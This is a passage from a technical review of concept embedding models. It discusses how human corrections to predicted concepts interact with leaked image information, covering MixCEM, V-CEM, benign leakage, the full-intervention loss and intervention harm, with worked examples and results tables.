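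Barbiero and colleagues designed the Deep Concept Reasoner in 2023 to keep the embeddings but make the last step readable. The model uses the vectors to build a logical rule for each class, then applies the rule to the concept probabilities. For each class, two small networks take every concept's vector as input. One determines whether the concept belongs in the rule, and the other whether it must be present or absent.

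Take the raven from the first section, with probabilities of 0.97 for "black wings", 0.75 for "medium size" and 0.20 for "large size". Suppose the networks write these two rules, and leave out all the other concepts:

raven: black wings AND large AND NOT medium

crow: black wings AND medium AND NOT large

The model evaluates the rules with fuzzy logic, which extends "and" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, and "and" takes the smallest value. The raven rule has a truth value of min(0.97, 0.20, 0.25) = 0.20 and the crow rule has a truth value of min(0.97, 0.75, 0.80) = 0.75, so the model predicts crow. The user can see that size caused the mistake. If she corrects the size to large and the rules stay the same, the raven rule's value rises to 0.97 and the crow rule's falls to 0.

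Barbiero and colleagues report improvements of up to 25% over other readable concept-based models. That comparison doesn't show how much performance is lost by using rules instead of a CEM's ordinary label predictor. The loss need not be large, because the model builds new rules for every image. For example, it can solve the XOR task by using "first AND NOT second" for one image and "second AND NOT first" for another. A linear label predictor can't solve this task from the two concept values.

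The same flexibility limits what the rules explain. Two faces in the CelebA task can have identical values for all six labelled concepts and belong to different classes. The Deep Concept Reasoner can still separate them by generating a different rule for class 180 for each face, one that the first face satisfies and one that the second does not. The user can read both rules but can't see why they differ, because the reason lies in the vectors. The extra information in the vectors no longer enters the class score directly, but it can still determine which rule the model applies.

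Causal concept embedding models make the relations between concepts readable too. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues proposed them in *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (2024), later renamed *Causal Concept Graph Models*. They arrange the concepts and the label in a directed graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. On a knee X-ray, for instance, one arrow might run from cartilage loss to joint space narrowing and another from narrowing to the severity grade. If a doctor corrects the cartilage loss, the model updates the narrowing and the grade. If she corrects the narrowing, the model updates only the grade, because corrections pass only from cause to effect. In energy-based and stochastic models, a correction instead spreads between related concepts in both directions.

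Dominici and colleagues report that their models match the accuracy of models without such a graph on the tasks they tried. But the graph describes how the model computes its predictions, which may differ from how the disease develops. If an arrow points the wrong way, a correction will change the wrong concepts, even if the graph is easy to read.

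## Corrections on unfamiliar inputs: leakage poisoning and its remedies (2025)

Most experiments on CEMs use test images from the same source as the training images. In practice, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces grainier X-rays, and the network may then miss a bone spur that a radiologist can still see. Corrections should be especially valuable in such cases, because the model makes many mistakes that a person could fix.

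In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a CEM to recognise 50 kinds of animal, then added noise to the test photographs. With every concept set to its true value, the model classified 98.9% of the normal photographs correctly, but only 44.8% of the noisy ones. They call the cause leakage poisoning. The extra information in the vectors makes a CEM accurate when concepts are missing, but it can become misleading when the input is unlike the training data, and a correction doesn't remove it.

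### When both embeddings are wrong

A CEM computes both of a concept's embeddings from the image, so an image unlike anything in the training data can distort both. A person correcting the concept can only choose between these two embeddings.

The white-winged bird in shadow shows how this happens. Its active embedding was (2, 0), its inactive embedding was (0, 1) and the label weights were (1, −1). Suppose the model predicts the right species whenever the score is above 0, and noise in a second copy of the photograph changes the active embedding to (0.3, 1.8) and the inactive one to (0.2, 0.36). These numbers are also invented. The scoring function from the earlier example gives this copy a concept probability of about 0.3. The table compares the CEM with the scalar bottleneck that multiplies the probability by 3 and subtracts 1.

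| | Normal photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score before correction | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Scalar score after correction | 2 | 2 |
| CEM score before correction | −0.7 | −0.56 |
| CEM score after correction | 2 | −1.5 |

When the person correctly says that the wings in the noisy copy are white, the CEM's score gets worse. The inactive embedding wouldn't give the right label either, since its score is −0.16. In the scalar model, the corrected value is 1 for any image, so noise can't affect it.

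RandInt doesn't prevent the problem, because it trains the active and inactive embeddings only on normal images. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted a CEM's bottlenecks in two dimensions, the noisy photographs formed a separate group from the normal ones, even with all the concepts corrected.

They propose a minimum standard for corrections, called bounded intervenability. If a person has supplied the true values of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those values. Someone who has told the model everything about a bird's bill shouldn't get a worse answer than they would from a table of bill types. A scalar bottleneck can meet this standard but loses accuracy when concepts are missing, while a CEM stays accurate when concepts are missing but may not meet the standard.

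### MixCEM: a fixed part and a part from the image

Their remedy, the mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM), splits each embedding into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so MixCEM uses uncertainty as a sign that the image-dependent part may be unreliable.

For each concept, the model works as follows.

1. It has two global embeddings, g⁺ for "present" and g⁻ for "absent". The model learns them during training, and they are the same for every image.
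2. An image network turns the image into a latent code, and two linear layers turn the code into two residuals, r⁺ and r⁻. These contain whatever the image adds to the global embeddings.
3. A scoring function, shared by all the concepts, estimates the concept probability p from g⁺ + r⁺ and g⁻ + r⁻.
4. The model computes the entropy of p in bits, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.
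5. It multiplies the residuals by 1 − H(p) and adds them to the global embeddings, so the active embedding is c⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺, and likewise for c⁻.
6. It mixes the two embeddings in the proportions p and 1 − p, as in a CEM, and passes the result to the label predictor.

The factor 1 − H(p) gates the residual, passing 92% of it when p is 0.99, 53% when p is 0.9 and only 3% when p is 0.6. The factor is symmetric around p = 0.5, so it also passes 53% when p is 0.1.

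When a person corrects a concept to "present", c⁺ replaces the mixture. The gate has to keep the value computed from the model's own prediction, because recomputing it from the corrected probability of 1 would give zero entropy and let the whole residual through.

Suppose the global active embedding for white wings is (1.6, 0.2), which scores 1.4 on its own. The residual is (0.4, −0.2) for the normal photograph and (−1.3, 1.6) for the noisy one. Adding the full residual would give the CEM's active embedding for each photograph. On the normal photograph, with p at 0.1, the gate passes 53% of the residual and the corrected score is 1.7. On the noisy one, with p at 0.3, it passes 12% and the corrected score is about 1.05. The correction now gives the right species in both cases.

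The gate fails if the model is confidently wrong. With a p of 0.01 on the noisy photograph, 92% of the residual would pass and the corrected score would be −1.3. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore recalibrate the probabilities after training with Platt scaling, which makes overconfident predictions less extreme. But they fit it on validation images, and good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. The gate also discards useful information on normal images whenever a concept is merely hard to see.

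### Three losses, including the prior loss

Training minimises

task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_p × prior loss.

The task loss and the concept loss are the same as in a CEM. The prior loss is a second task loss, measured on a bottleneck that contains only the global embeddings selected by the true concept labels. If a training bird has white wings and no crest, the label predictor receives g⁺ for white wings and g⁻ for the crest, with no residuals, and must predict the species from these embeddings. Without this term, the global embeddings might contain little useful information, leaving the label predictor with almost none when the gate closes. The prior loss resembles a full-intervention loss, which measures the task loss after every labelled concept is set to its true value, but the prior loss also removes the image's contribution.

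The name comes from a Bayesian interpretation of the model. The global embeddings represent the model's information about a concept before it processes the image, and the residuals are evidence that updates them.

During training, MixCEM also applies RandInt with a probability of 0.25 and randomly sets residuals to zero so that the label predictor learns to work without some of them. At test time, it draws 50 bottlenecks with different residuals missing and averages the predictions. This adds little delay. A prediction on the bird dataset CUB took 1.50 milliseconds, compared with 1.44 for a CEM. Training took 50 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for a CEM and 54 for an IntCEM.

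### Corrections on noisy photographs

The main experiments used CUB, CelebA, AwA2 and CIFAR-10, with complete and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2. The incomplete CUB has 22 of the 112 concepts, and the incomplete AwA2 has nine of 85, including "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary". CIFAR-10 has no human concept labels, so the researchers used 143 text descriptions and CLIP, an image-and-text model, to label the images automatically. Every model except the ProbCBM had a linear label predictor.

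The unfamiliar inputs were photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random colour values to their maximum or minimum. The noise changed at most 10% of the values, so a person could still make out the photographs, but the models mostly couldn't classify them. Without corrections, the CEM's accuracy on the incomplete CUB fell from 74.4% to 6.8%, and MixCEM's fell from 74.6% to 11.6%.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, with all labelled concepts set to their true values. The first number in each cell is for normal photographs and the second is for noisy ones.

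| Model | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | CelebA, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, joint | 99.5 / 99.5 | 69.6 / 69.6 | 79.6 / 79.6 | 40.2 / 40.2 |
| Hybrid | 99.5 / 99.3 | 92.4 / 28.6 | 87.5 / 24.3 | 36.4 / 10.9 |
| ProbCBM | 100.0 / 100.0 | 75.6 / 75.6 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 63.0 / 63.0 |
| CEM | 98.9 / 44.8 | 96.7 / 35.5 | 92.1 / 44.6 | 54.8 / 11.8 |
| IntCEM | 99.6 / 64.7 | 96.8 / 42.1 | 96.1 / 78.0 | 68.8 / 33.2 |
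| MixCEM | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.5 / 83.7 | 96.6 / 90.4 | 69.2 / 62.5 |

The scalar model and the ProbCBM have the same accuracy on both kinds of photograph because their fully corrected bottlenecks contain nothing from the image. The CEM's results on the complete AwA2 are the clearest evidence of poisoning. The 85 true values are enough to identify every animal, but the CEM still got more than half of the noisy photographs wrong. IntCEM training reduced the damage but didn't come close to removing it.

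When the concept set is complete, MixCEM has little advantage over a much simpler model. A scalar bottleneck also recovered almost completely on AwA2, and its accuracy on noisy photographs, averaged over the whole intervention curve, was 71%, compared with 77% for MixCEM and 32% for the CEM. The hybrid recovered too, despite its unnamed units, so an extra path from the image isn't always harmful. Whether it is harmful presumably depends on how much the label predictor has learned to rely on it.

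MixCEM is most useful when concepts are missing. On noisy photographs with nine AwA2 concepts, it was 48 points ahead of the CEM and 8 ahead of the ProbCBM. The lead over the ProbCBM matters more, because it suggests that MixCEM extracted useful information from the noisy image as well as using the labels. In the same comparison on the incomplete CUB, MixCEM led by 2.6 points.

CelebA doesn't support that conclusion. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that MixCEM exceeds the best accuracy the concept labels allow on this dataset, which they estimate at 54.8%. But the ProbCBM reached 63.0% using only those labels, so the estimate is too low, and MixCEM's 62.5% on noisy faces doesn't exceed the real limit. The estimate comes from a small network trained with each concept hidden a quarter of the time. With nine concepts, eight or more are hidden in only about one training example in 10,000,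 so the estimate may be even less reliable when a person has corrected only one or two.

The 63.0% also affects how to interpret the 2023 gap on the same face task between the fully corrected IntCEM (70.0%) and the independently trained scalar model (29.4%). If the six labels alone are enough to reach 63% accuracy, the scalar model performed far below what the labels allow, and information beyond them may account for only a few points of the IntCEM's accuracy.

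Judging by the estimated limits, MixCEM mostly met the standard of bounded intervenability. It stayed above the limits on both versions of AwA2 and on the incomplete CUB. On CIFAR-10 it fell below the limit as soon as corrections began. On CelebA it was below the limit at three of the four intermediate points the researchers tabulate, though they describe the shortfall as brief. They blame unreliable concept labels in both datasets.

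All these results assume that someone can supply the true concept values. The 85 AwA2 concepts include "smelly", "nocturnal" and "hibernate", which nobody can see in a photograph. A person could supply these values only after recognising the animal, and would then have little need for the model to classify it.

### Normal photographs and other kinds of shift

Before any corrections, MixCEM is slightly less accurate than the CEM on some sets of normal photographs. It was 1.1 points behind on AwA2, 1.4 points behind on both the incomplete AwA2 and CIFAR-10, roughly level on both versions of CUB, and slightly ahead on CelebA. Once corrections begin, it does about as well as an IntCEM, but its training doesn't require the computationally intensive sampling of correction sequences.

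According to the paper's abstract, MixCEM improves accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even without corrections, but the evidence is mixed. With 5% noise on the incomplete version of CUB, MixCEM reached 29.7% accuracy and the CEM 24.1%. With 10% noise on AwA2, the CEM did slightly better, reaching 20.2% compared with 17.8% for MixCEM.

The researchers also shrank, blurred, rotated and rescaled the photographs. MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than CEMs and IntCEMs after full correction on images reduced to a quarter of their size.

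Another test trained models on handwritten digits and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models had to judge whether 11 digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum total, and were trained with concept labels for only five of the digits. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, 7 higher than the IntCEM's and 3 higher than the ProbCBM's. The gap to the CEM probably overstates the effect of the change in images, because the researchers found CEMs very difficult to train for this task.

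A shift is hardest to detect when the image still looks normal. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but changes at test time. For example, every training photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird has an aircraft carrier in the background, while the test photographs have a sauna. A model that relies on the background could be wrong with high confidence, in which case the gate would stay open.

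With an incomplete concept set and every concept corrected, MixCEM was still more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM on the changed backgrounds. With the complete set and no corrections, however, ProbCBMs, scalar models and hybrids all did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed embeddings make a model less likely to learn the background because they can't encode it.

It isn't clear how much of MixCEM's success comes from the gate. The ablations vary the loss weights, the random removal of residuals, the calibration and RandInt, but they leave the gate in place. Calibration helped on noisy images from the incomplete CUB and AwA2, which suggests that the gate contributes, though calibration made results worse on CelebA. A low weight on the prior loss made corrections less effective on both normal and noisy images, so the prior loss seems responsible for at least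 part of the improvement.

### Training without a concept loss

One of these experiments used a quarter of the incomplete CUB's training images and set the weight of the concept loss to zero. Correcting MixCEM's concepts still made it much more accurate on both normal and noisy photographs. The researchers credit the prior loss, which trains the label predictor on true concept values whether or not the model can predict them.

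Training this way still requires concept labels, because both the prior loss and RandInt use them. But nothing trains p directly to match the concept, and the researchers report that concept predictions got worse when the weight was too low. They recommend a weight between 1 and 2.5.

A steep intervention curve therefore shows that the label predictor makes good use of true concept values, but not that the concept probabilities shown to the user are reliable. Users rely on those probabilities to decide which concepts to correct, so a model can perform very well in a simulation that supplies every true value and still give real users poor guidance about where its mistakes are.

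### V-CEM: replacing the vector altogether

The variational concept embedding model, introduced in *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), handles corrected concepts more simply, by replacing the image-dependent vector with a fixed one. A ProbCBM does the same, but V-CEM trains everything together, so the vectors of uncorrected concepts can still carry extra information for the task.

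The model starts from an assumption about how embeddings ought to arise. The image determines the concept, the concept determines the embedding v, and the embedding determines the label. This assumption gives each concept a prior, which is the distribution its embedding should have if only the concept's value mattered:

v ~ N(μ⁺, I) if the concept is present

v ~ N(μ⁻, I) if the concept is absent

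N(μ⁺, I) is a Gaussian distribution centred on μ⁺ with a variance of 1 in every direction. The model learns the centres μ⁺ and μ⁻, which are the same for all images.

The embeddings the model uses come from a second distribution, the approximate posterior, which also depends on the image. A network takes the image x and the concept c and outputs a mean μ̂ and a variance σ² for each of the embedding's m entries. The model then draws the embedding v from the resulting Gaussian.

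Training then has to keep the second distribution close to the first. De Santis and colleagues derive the loss from a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct concepts and label:

log p(c, y | x) ≥ log p(c | x) + E[log p(y | v)] − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term on the right corresponds to the concept loss and the second to the task loss, averaged over draws of v. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For one concept it equals

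½ (‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σσ² − m − Σ ln σ²),

where μ is μ⁺ or μ⁻, depending on the concept's value. It is zero only when the mean matches the centre and every variance is 1. For example, if μ⁺ is (1.6, 0.2), an embedding with mean (2, 0) and variances of 1 has a divergence of ½ × (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.1. The squared distance pulls embeddings towards two fixed points, much like the penalty in the minimal model of Almudévar and colleagues.

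A weight λ_p sets the strength of the pull. When it is zero, the embeddings are as unconstrained as in a CEM. As it grows, the embeddings depend less on the image and the model approaches a scalar bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues set λ_p to 0.05. In their tests, higher values made corrections more effective on noisy inputs but reduced accuracy on normal ones.

When a person corrects a concept to "present", the fixed vector μ⁺ replaces v. In the example of the white-winged bird, the corrected score is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for every photograph, however noisy. The model doesn't have to detect whether the input is unfamiliar. RandInt makes the same replacement during training with a probability of 0.25, so the label predictor learns to use the fixed vectors.

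### Tests on images and text

De Santis and colleagues used three image tasks and two text tasks. Two of the image tasks use handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. In one, the model predicts whether a digit is even or odd, and in the other it predicts the sum of two digits. The third image task uses CelebA but differs from the 256-class CelebA task. It has seven concepts, such as "smiling" and "no beard", and the model predicts three other attributes (wavy hair, black hair and male). The text tasks use restaurant reviews (CEBaB), with concepts for food, service, ambience and noise, and film reviews (IMDB), with concepts such as acting and storyline. In every task, a fixed pretrained network first converts the image or text to numbers.

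The table gives accuracy on normal inputs, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Even or odd | Sum of digits | CelebA | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.6 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| Scalar, linear predictor | 98.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 87.3 |
| Scalar, two-layer predictor | 98.8 | 68.6 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| ProbCBM | 97.4 | 27.3 | 51.6 | 77.9 | 85.9 |
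| CEM | 98.8 | 69.8 | 64.5 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| V-CEM | 98.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 79.6 | 87.9 |

V-CEM matched or nearly matched the CEM everywhere, so the pull towards the fixed vectors hardly hurt performance on normal inputs. On the sum task, there was a large gap between V-CEM and the first scalar model, but giving the scalar model a second layer closed most of it, so embeddings explain little of the gap. On CelebA the second layer hardly helped, which suggests that the seven concepts leave out information the task needs.

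To create unfamiliar inputs, the researchers blended each input with random Gaussian noise, ranging from no noise to pure noise, and corrected a growing share of the misclassified concepts. They report the results only as curves. The CEM barely responded to corrections on noisy inputs. V-CEM responded about as well as the scalar models, and better than the ProbCBM on every dataset except the film reviews.

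De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that these tests cover a narrower range of shifts than the MixCEM experiments. Noise is also an odd choice for text, since it can only alter the numbers that represent a review, not its words. A real shift in restaurant reviews might be a new kind of cuisine or new slang, and random noise may not affect a model in the same way.

They also measured how tightly the vectors for "present" and "absent" cluster, using a score with a maximum of 1. On the even-or-odd task, V-CEM scored 0.98 and the CEM 0.65. On CelebA, where the extra information matters most for accuracy, V-CEM scored 0.41, closer to the CEM's 0.32 than to the linear scalar model's 0.73. V-CEM therefore seems to keep a good deal of image information in its uncorrected vectors when the task benefits from it.

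### What each remedy gives up

V-CEM protects corrected concepts completely, but it loses the image's extra information even when the image is normal. Once a person has supplied every concept, it can predict only from those labels. The ProbCBM has the same restriction, and with nine AwA2 concepts it reached only 75.6% on normal photographs, compared with 98.5% for MixCEM.

The published tests of V-CEM barely show this loss. On normal faces, V-CEM predicted 83% of the concepts correctly, and the researchers corrected only the wrong ones, about one of the seven per face. The other six vectors kept their image information. A user who also confirmed the correct concepts would replace those vectors too, which might lower the accuracy even though the confirmations were right.

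MixCEM keeps much of that information but depends on its uncertainty to detect a bad input. It also has more settings to tune, and corrections don't always restore its normal accuracy. With nine AwA2 concepts, its accuracy after full correction was still 15 points lower on noisy photographs than on normal ones.

Neither model reliably helps with concepts that nobody can correct. If noise also hides a bird's wings from the person making corrections, V-CEM still uses the vector it computed from the noisy image. It also cannot warn the user that an input is unfamiliar. MixCEM reduces the residual when it is uncertain, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that some of the poisoning may remain.

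The two groups didn't test each other's models, and each group's results favour its own design. If the concept set is complete and the main concern is noisy inputs and frequent corrections, their experiments give little reason to choose either design over a scalar bottleneck. If the set is incomplete, the choice depends largely on whether the model's uncertainty rises on the inputs it will receive in use, which a user can check beforehand with a small sample.

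## When extra information helps and when corrections do harm (2026)

MixCEM and V-CEM limit how much image information reaches the label predictor when an input is unfamiliar or a person corrects a concept. Many researchers would remove all information beyond the named concepts, even for familiar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this would make concept-based models too inaccurate for most real tasks, and that a model can keep the extra information and still respond well to corrections. Later work tested that claim by simulating corrections to only some concepts, since most users would not check them all.

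### The case against leakage

Critics worry that correcting a concept also changes whatever else its representation contains, as in the earlier example of the tumour's grade. Almudévar and colleagues conclude that leakage compromises the validity of interventions. They also suggest that CEMs may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models, because richer representations tend to amplify leakage.

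Critics also complain that users can't follow the model's reasoning, because the concept probabilities show only part of what the label predictor uses. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls the interpretability of standard models questionable whenever the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack, a situation it considers common in practice.

Attempts to separate the concepts have had limited success. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which trains a network so that its concept representations are uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated quantities can contain a lot of information about each other. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

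Extra information also raises safety concerns. A label predictor may use it to learn a shortcut, such as recognising a species by the background of its training photographs, and then fail when the background changes. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that this worry is legitimate but replies that ordinary networks learn shortcuts too. That reply doesn't cover leakage poisoning, which depends on how a model stores its extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found it in CEMs but not in scalar bottlenecks.

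### Why accuracy may require leakage

The argument for leakage starts from incomplete concept sets. If the concepts leave out I(Y; X | C) bits about the label, a representation that contains only their true values leaves out the same bits, no matter how well the model is trained. On the CelebA face task, 2 bits would be missing if the eight attributes were balanced and independent. The designer must either let the missing information reach the label predictor or accept lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga rejects lower accuracy, citing user studies that suggest people don't want to give up accuracy for interpretability.

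Another option is to name more concepts, and some systems use large pretrained models to propose and label them automatically. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these systems tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests, which implies that their concept lists are incomplete. The systems also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the field, and specialised tasks may have neither.

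The reply to the complaint about reasoning is less convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. But a bottleneck that passes only yes/no values fully explains its predictions, because they depend only on those values. It is often wrong because those values can't fully explain the correct label. A leaky model is right more often, but the user sees only some of the reasons for its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga still considers partial explanations useful, since human experts also sometimes explain their judgements only in part.

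### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections. The definition splits each concept i's representation into a concept part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which contains everything else. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

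R is all the residuals together, C₋ᵢ is the true labels of all the other concepts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ is their representations. Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localisation means that the concept part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

On the face task, with balanced and independent attributes, sufficiency requires the residuals to contain the 2 bits from the two unlabelled attributes. If the label predictor already has five of the six labelled attributes, the true value of the sixth would add 1 bit, so localisation requires the sixth attribute's concept part to add 1 bit too. If the residuals also recorded the sixth attribute, its concept part would add nothing and localisation would fail. The label predictor could then read the attribute from the residuals and ignore a correction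 to it.

A hybrid bottleneck separates named units from unnamed ones, but a CEM has no such division. The natural division treats the concept probability as the concept part and the two embeddings as the residual, since a correction replaces the probability and leaves the embeddings unchanged, but it fails localisation for every concept that matters to the label. This is because a CEM computes the probability from the embeddings, so the probability adds no information once the embeddings are known. Another division of the mixed vector might satisfy localisation, but the definition only assumes that one exists.

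The two conditions describe only the representations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a hybrid may satisfy both and still hardly respond to corrections, because its label predictor has learned to rely on the unnamed units. Benign leakage is therefore proposed as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a model to be both accurate and correctable.

### The full-intervention loss

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss to encourage benign leakage. This term, the full-intervention loss, is the task loss measured with every labelled concept set to its true value. It requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM increased total training time by 10%.

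The link to sufficiency follows from a short calculation. After a full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residuals R. If the predictor is flexible enough, its lowest possible cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains, which is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The term H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information that sufficiency requires. On the idealised face task, H(Y | C) is 2 bits, so residuals that contain 1.5 bits of the missing information allow a loss of 0.5 bits. The calculation assumes that a correction replaces the concept part and leaves the residuals unchanged, so it doesn't explain why a network would learn to localise its concepts.

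Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because it is the simpler solution. If the label predictor uses the values a correction changes, the correction gives it the true concept directly. Otherwise the encoder would have to store the same concept again somewhere else. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple solutions, so a heavy weight on the full-intervention loss should favour localisation.

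A test on the bird dataset CUB supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 units in its next-to-last layer, and set them to the true values of 22 concepts when computing the full-intervention loss. The network became responsive to corrections. The chosen units also came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 (50 is chance), although no part of the loss trained them to. The label predictor probably learns what a 1 in a given unit implies, and the encoder can then reduce the ordinary task loss by producing a high value when the concept is present. Models with a concept loss still predicted the concepts much better, with an AUC of about 94 on the same task.

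The full-intervention loss is also related to several older methods. Independent training, in which the label predictor learns only from true concepts, is the limit as the weight on this loss becomes very large. MixCEM's prior loss is a stricter version that also removes the image's contribution. IntCEM's training penalises errors that remain after a sequence of corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga treats RandInt, which corrects random concepts during training, as an approximation of the same loss. The approximation is loose because, with 22 concepts and the usual probability of 0.25, RandInt corrects all of them about once in 18 trillion draws. It mostly trains the model with only some concepts corrected, which is relevant to the harm that partial corrections can do.

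### Tests with 22 bird concepts

The main tests used models with a linear label predictor on the incomplete version of CUB, which has 22 concepts. CEMs trained with RandInt became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts, but CEMs trained without it hardly improved. Hybrids with 500 unnamed units and jointly trained scalar models that pass logits also failed to improve. With all 112 concepts, all these models improved after corrections, although CEMs without RandInt gained very little. The failures therefore depend partly on missing concepts.

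Adding the full-intervention loss restored the response to interventions in all three kinds of model. The hybrid's recovery is the most surprising, because RandInt had not fixed the same weakness in 2022. The results appear as intervention curves, and Espinosa Zarlenga chose each model's weight for the loss by the area under its curve on validation data.

ProbCBMs also responded well to corrections. This is not evidence that leakage and corrections are compatible, because a correction in a ProbCBM inserts a fixed anchor. Espinosa Zarlenga instead groups ProbCBMs with CEMs, as models in which a correction swaps one image-dependent vector for another and so preserves the leaked information.

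CEMs and hybrids trained with the full-intervention loss also responded well on four more tasks:

- CUB with all 312 of its original attributes, many of them noisy
- CIFAR-10 with automatically labelled concepts
- the animal dataset AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts
- SUN, a set of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class

The results were less consistent for scalar models, in which corrections erase the leaked information. On AwA2, the loss made jointly trained sigmoid models more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but the joint models' accuracy fell once corrections began.

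### A leaky hybrid that looks interpretable

Espinosa Zarlenga responded to the complaint about unreadable reasoning by comparing two models. One was a hybrid with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, trained with the full-intervention loss. The other was an independent scalar model, which leaks much less.

| Measure | Large hybrid | Independent scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy without corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
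| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also had a larger area under its intervention curve. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the label predictors of the hybrid and the independent model by listing the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. The two lists shared 4.31 units on average. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, which is not a statistically significant difference. A hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss shared 2.01 with the independent model. Five units picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with a given list.

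These figures show that the loss made the named concepts important to the hybrid's label predictor, but not that the unnamed units are unimportant. An unnamed unit's values can be on any scale, and a unit with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. The effects of five hundred small weights can also add up. The accuracies suggest that they do, because the two models must disagree about the species in at least a quarter of the photographs, even though they predict the concepts about equally well.

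Concept AUC is similarly limited because it measures whether the displayed probabilities are right, not what else the label predictor uses. Espinosa Zarlenga presents all these measures as proxies taken from earlier work, and concludes that most claims about leakage and interpretability are unfalsifiable because critics don't define interpretability. But researchers could easily test at least one version of the complaint by measuring how often a person can predict the hybrid's output from its 22 concept probabilities alone. A poor result would support the critics even if the hybrid scored well on every proxy.

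The comparison of weights also can't be repeated directly for a CEM, whose label predictor has no single weight for each concept.

### How a correct answer can break a prediction

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues showed that sufficiency and localisation don't prevent corrections from doing harm. The group includes both Espinosa Zarlenga and one of the researchers behind *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, so it draws on both sides of the dispute. For a set S of concepts, they define intervention harm as

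average task loss after correcting the concepts in S − average task loss before any corrections.

A positive value means true information made the predictions worse. The result is called endpoint harm if S contains every labelled concept and partial harm if it contains only some. Both are averages, so a set of corrections can be safe overall and still harm particular images.

An invented example, which is not the paper's proof, shows how corrections can do harm. Four equally common bird species differ in two features, white wings and a hooked bill, and only white wings has a concept label. The model gets the wings wrong in 10% of photographs, equally often in both directions. One unnamed unit records whether the bill is hooked. Another, the error unit, is 1 whenever the wing prediction is wrong, and the label predictor then reverses that prediction. The table shows what happens for a white-winged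 bird.

| Wing prediction | Concept value | Error unit | Wings according to the label predictor | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | white | right |
| Wrong, before correction | 0 | 1 | white | right |
| Wrong, after correction | 1 | 1 | not white | wrong |

Correcting the wing value lowers the model's accuracy in identifying species from 100% to 90%, because the error unit stays at 1 and the label predictor reverses a value that is now true. Yet both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly. The unnamed units contain the bill shape, which is the only information the concepts lack, and the wing value still adds 1 bit that the label predictor can't get elsewhere.

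The example is extreme, because a network that could detect its mistakes so well would not normally make them. In a milder, more plausible case, a label predictor trained only on predicted concepts may learn to compensate for their usual errors, and it will keep compensating after a person corrects them.

### The theorem

Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm has no upper limit. For any ε > 0 and any M > 0, there is a task and a model for which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by less than ε, and correcting the concept increases the expected squared error by more than M.

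Their proof uses a numerical label,

Y = C + bU,

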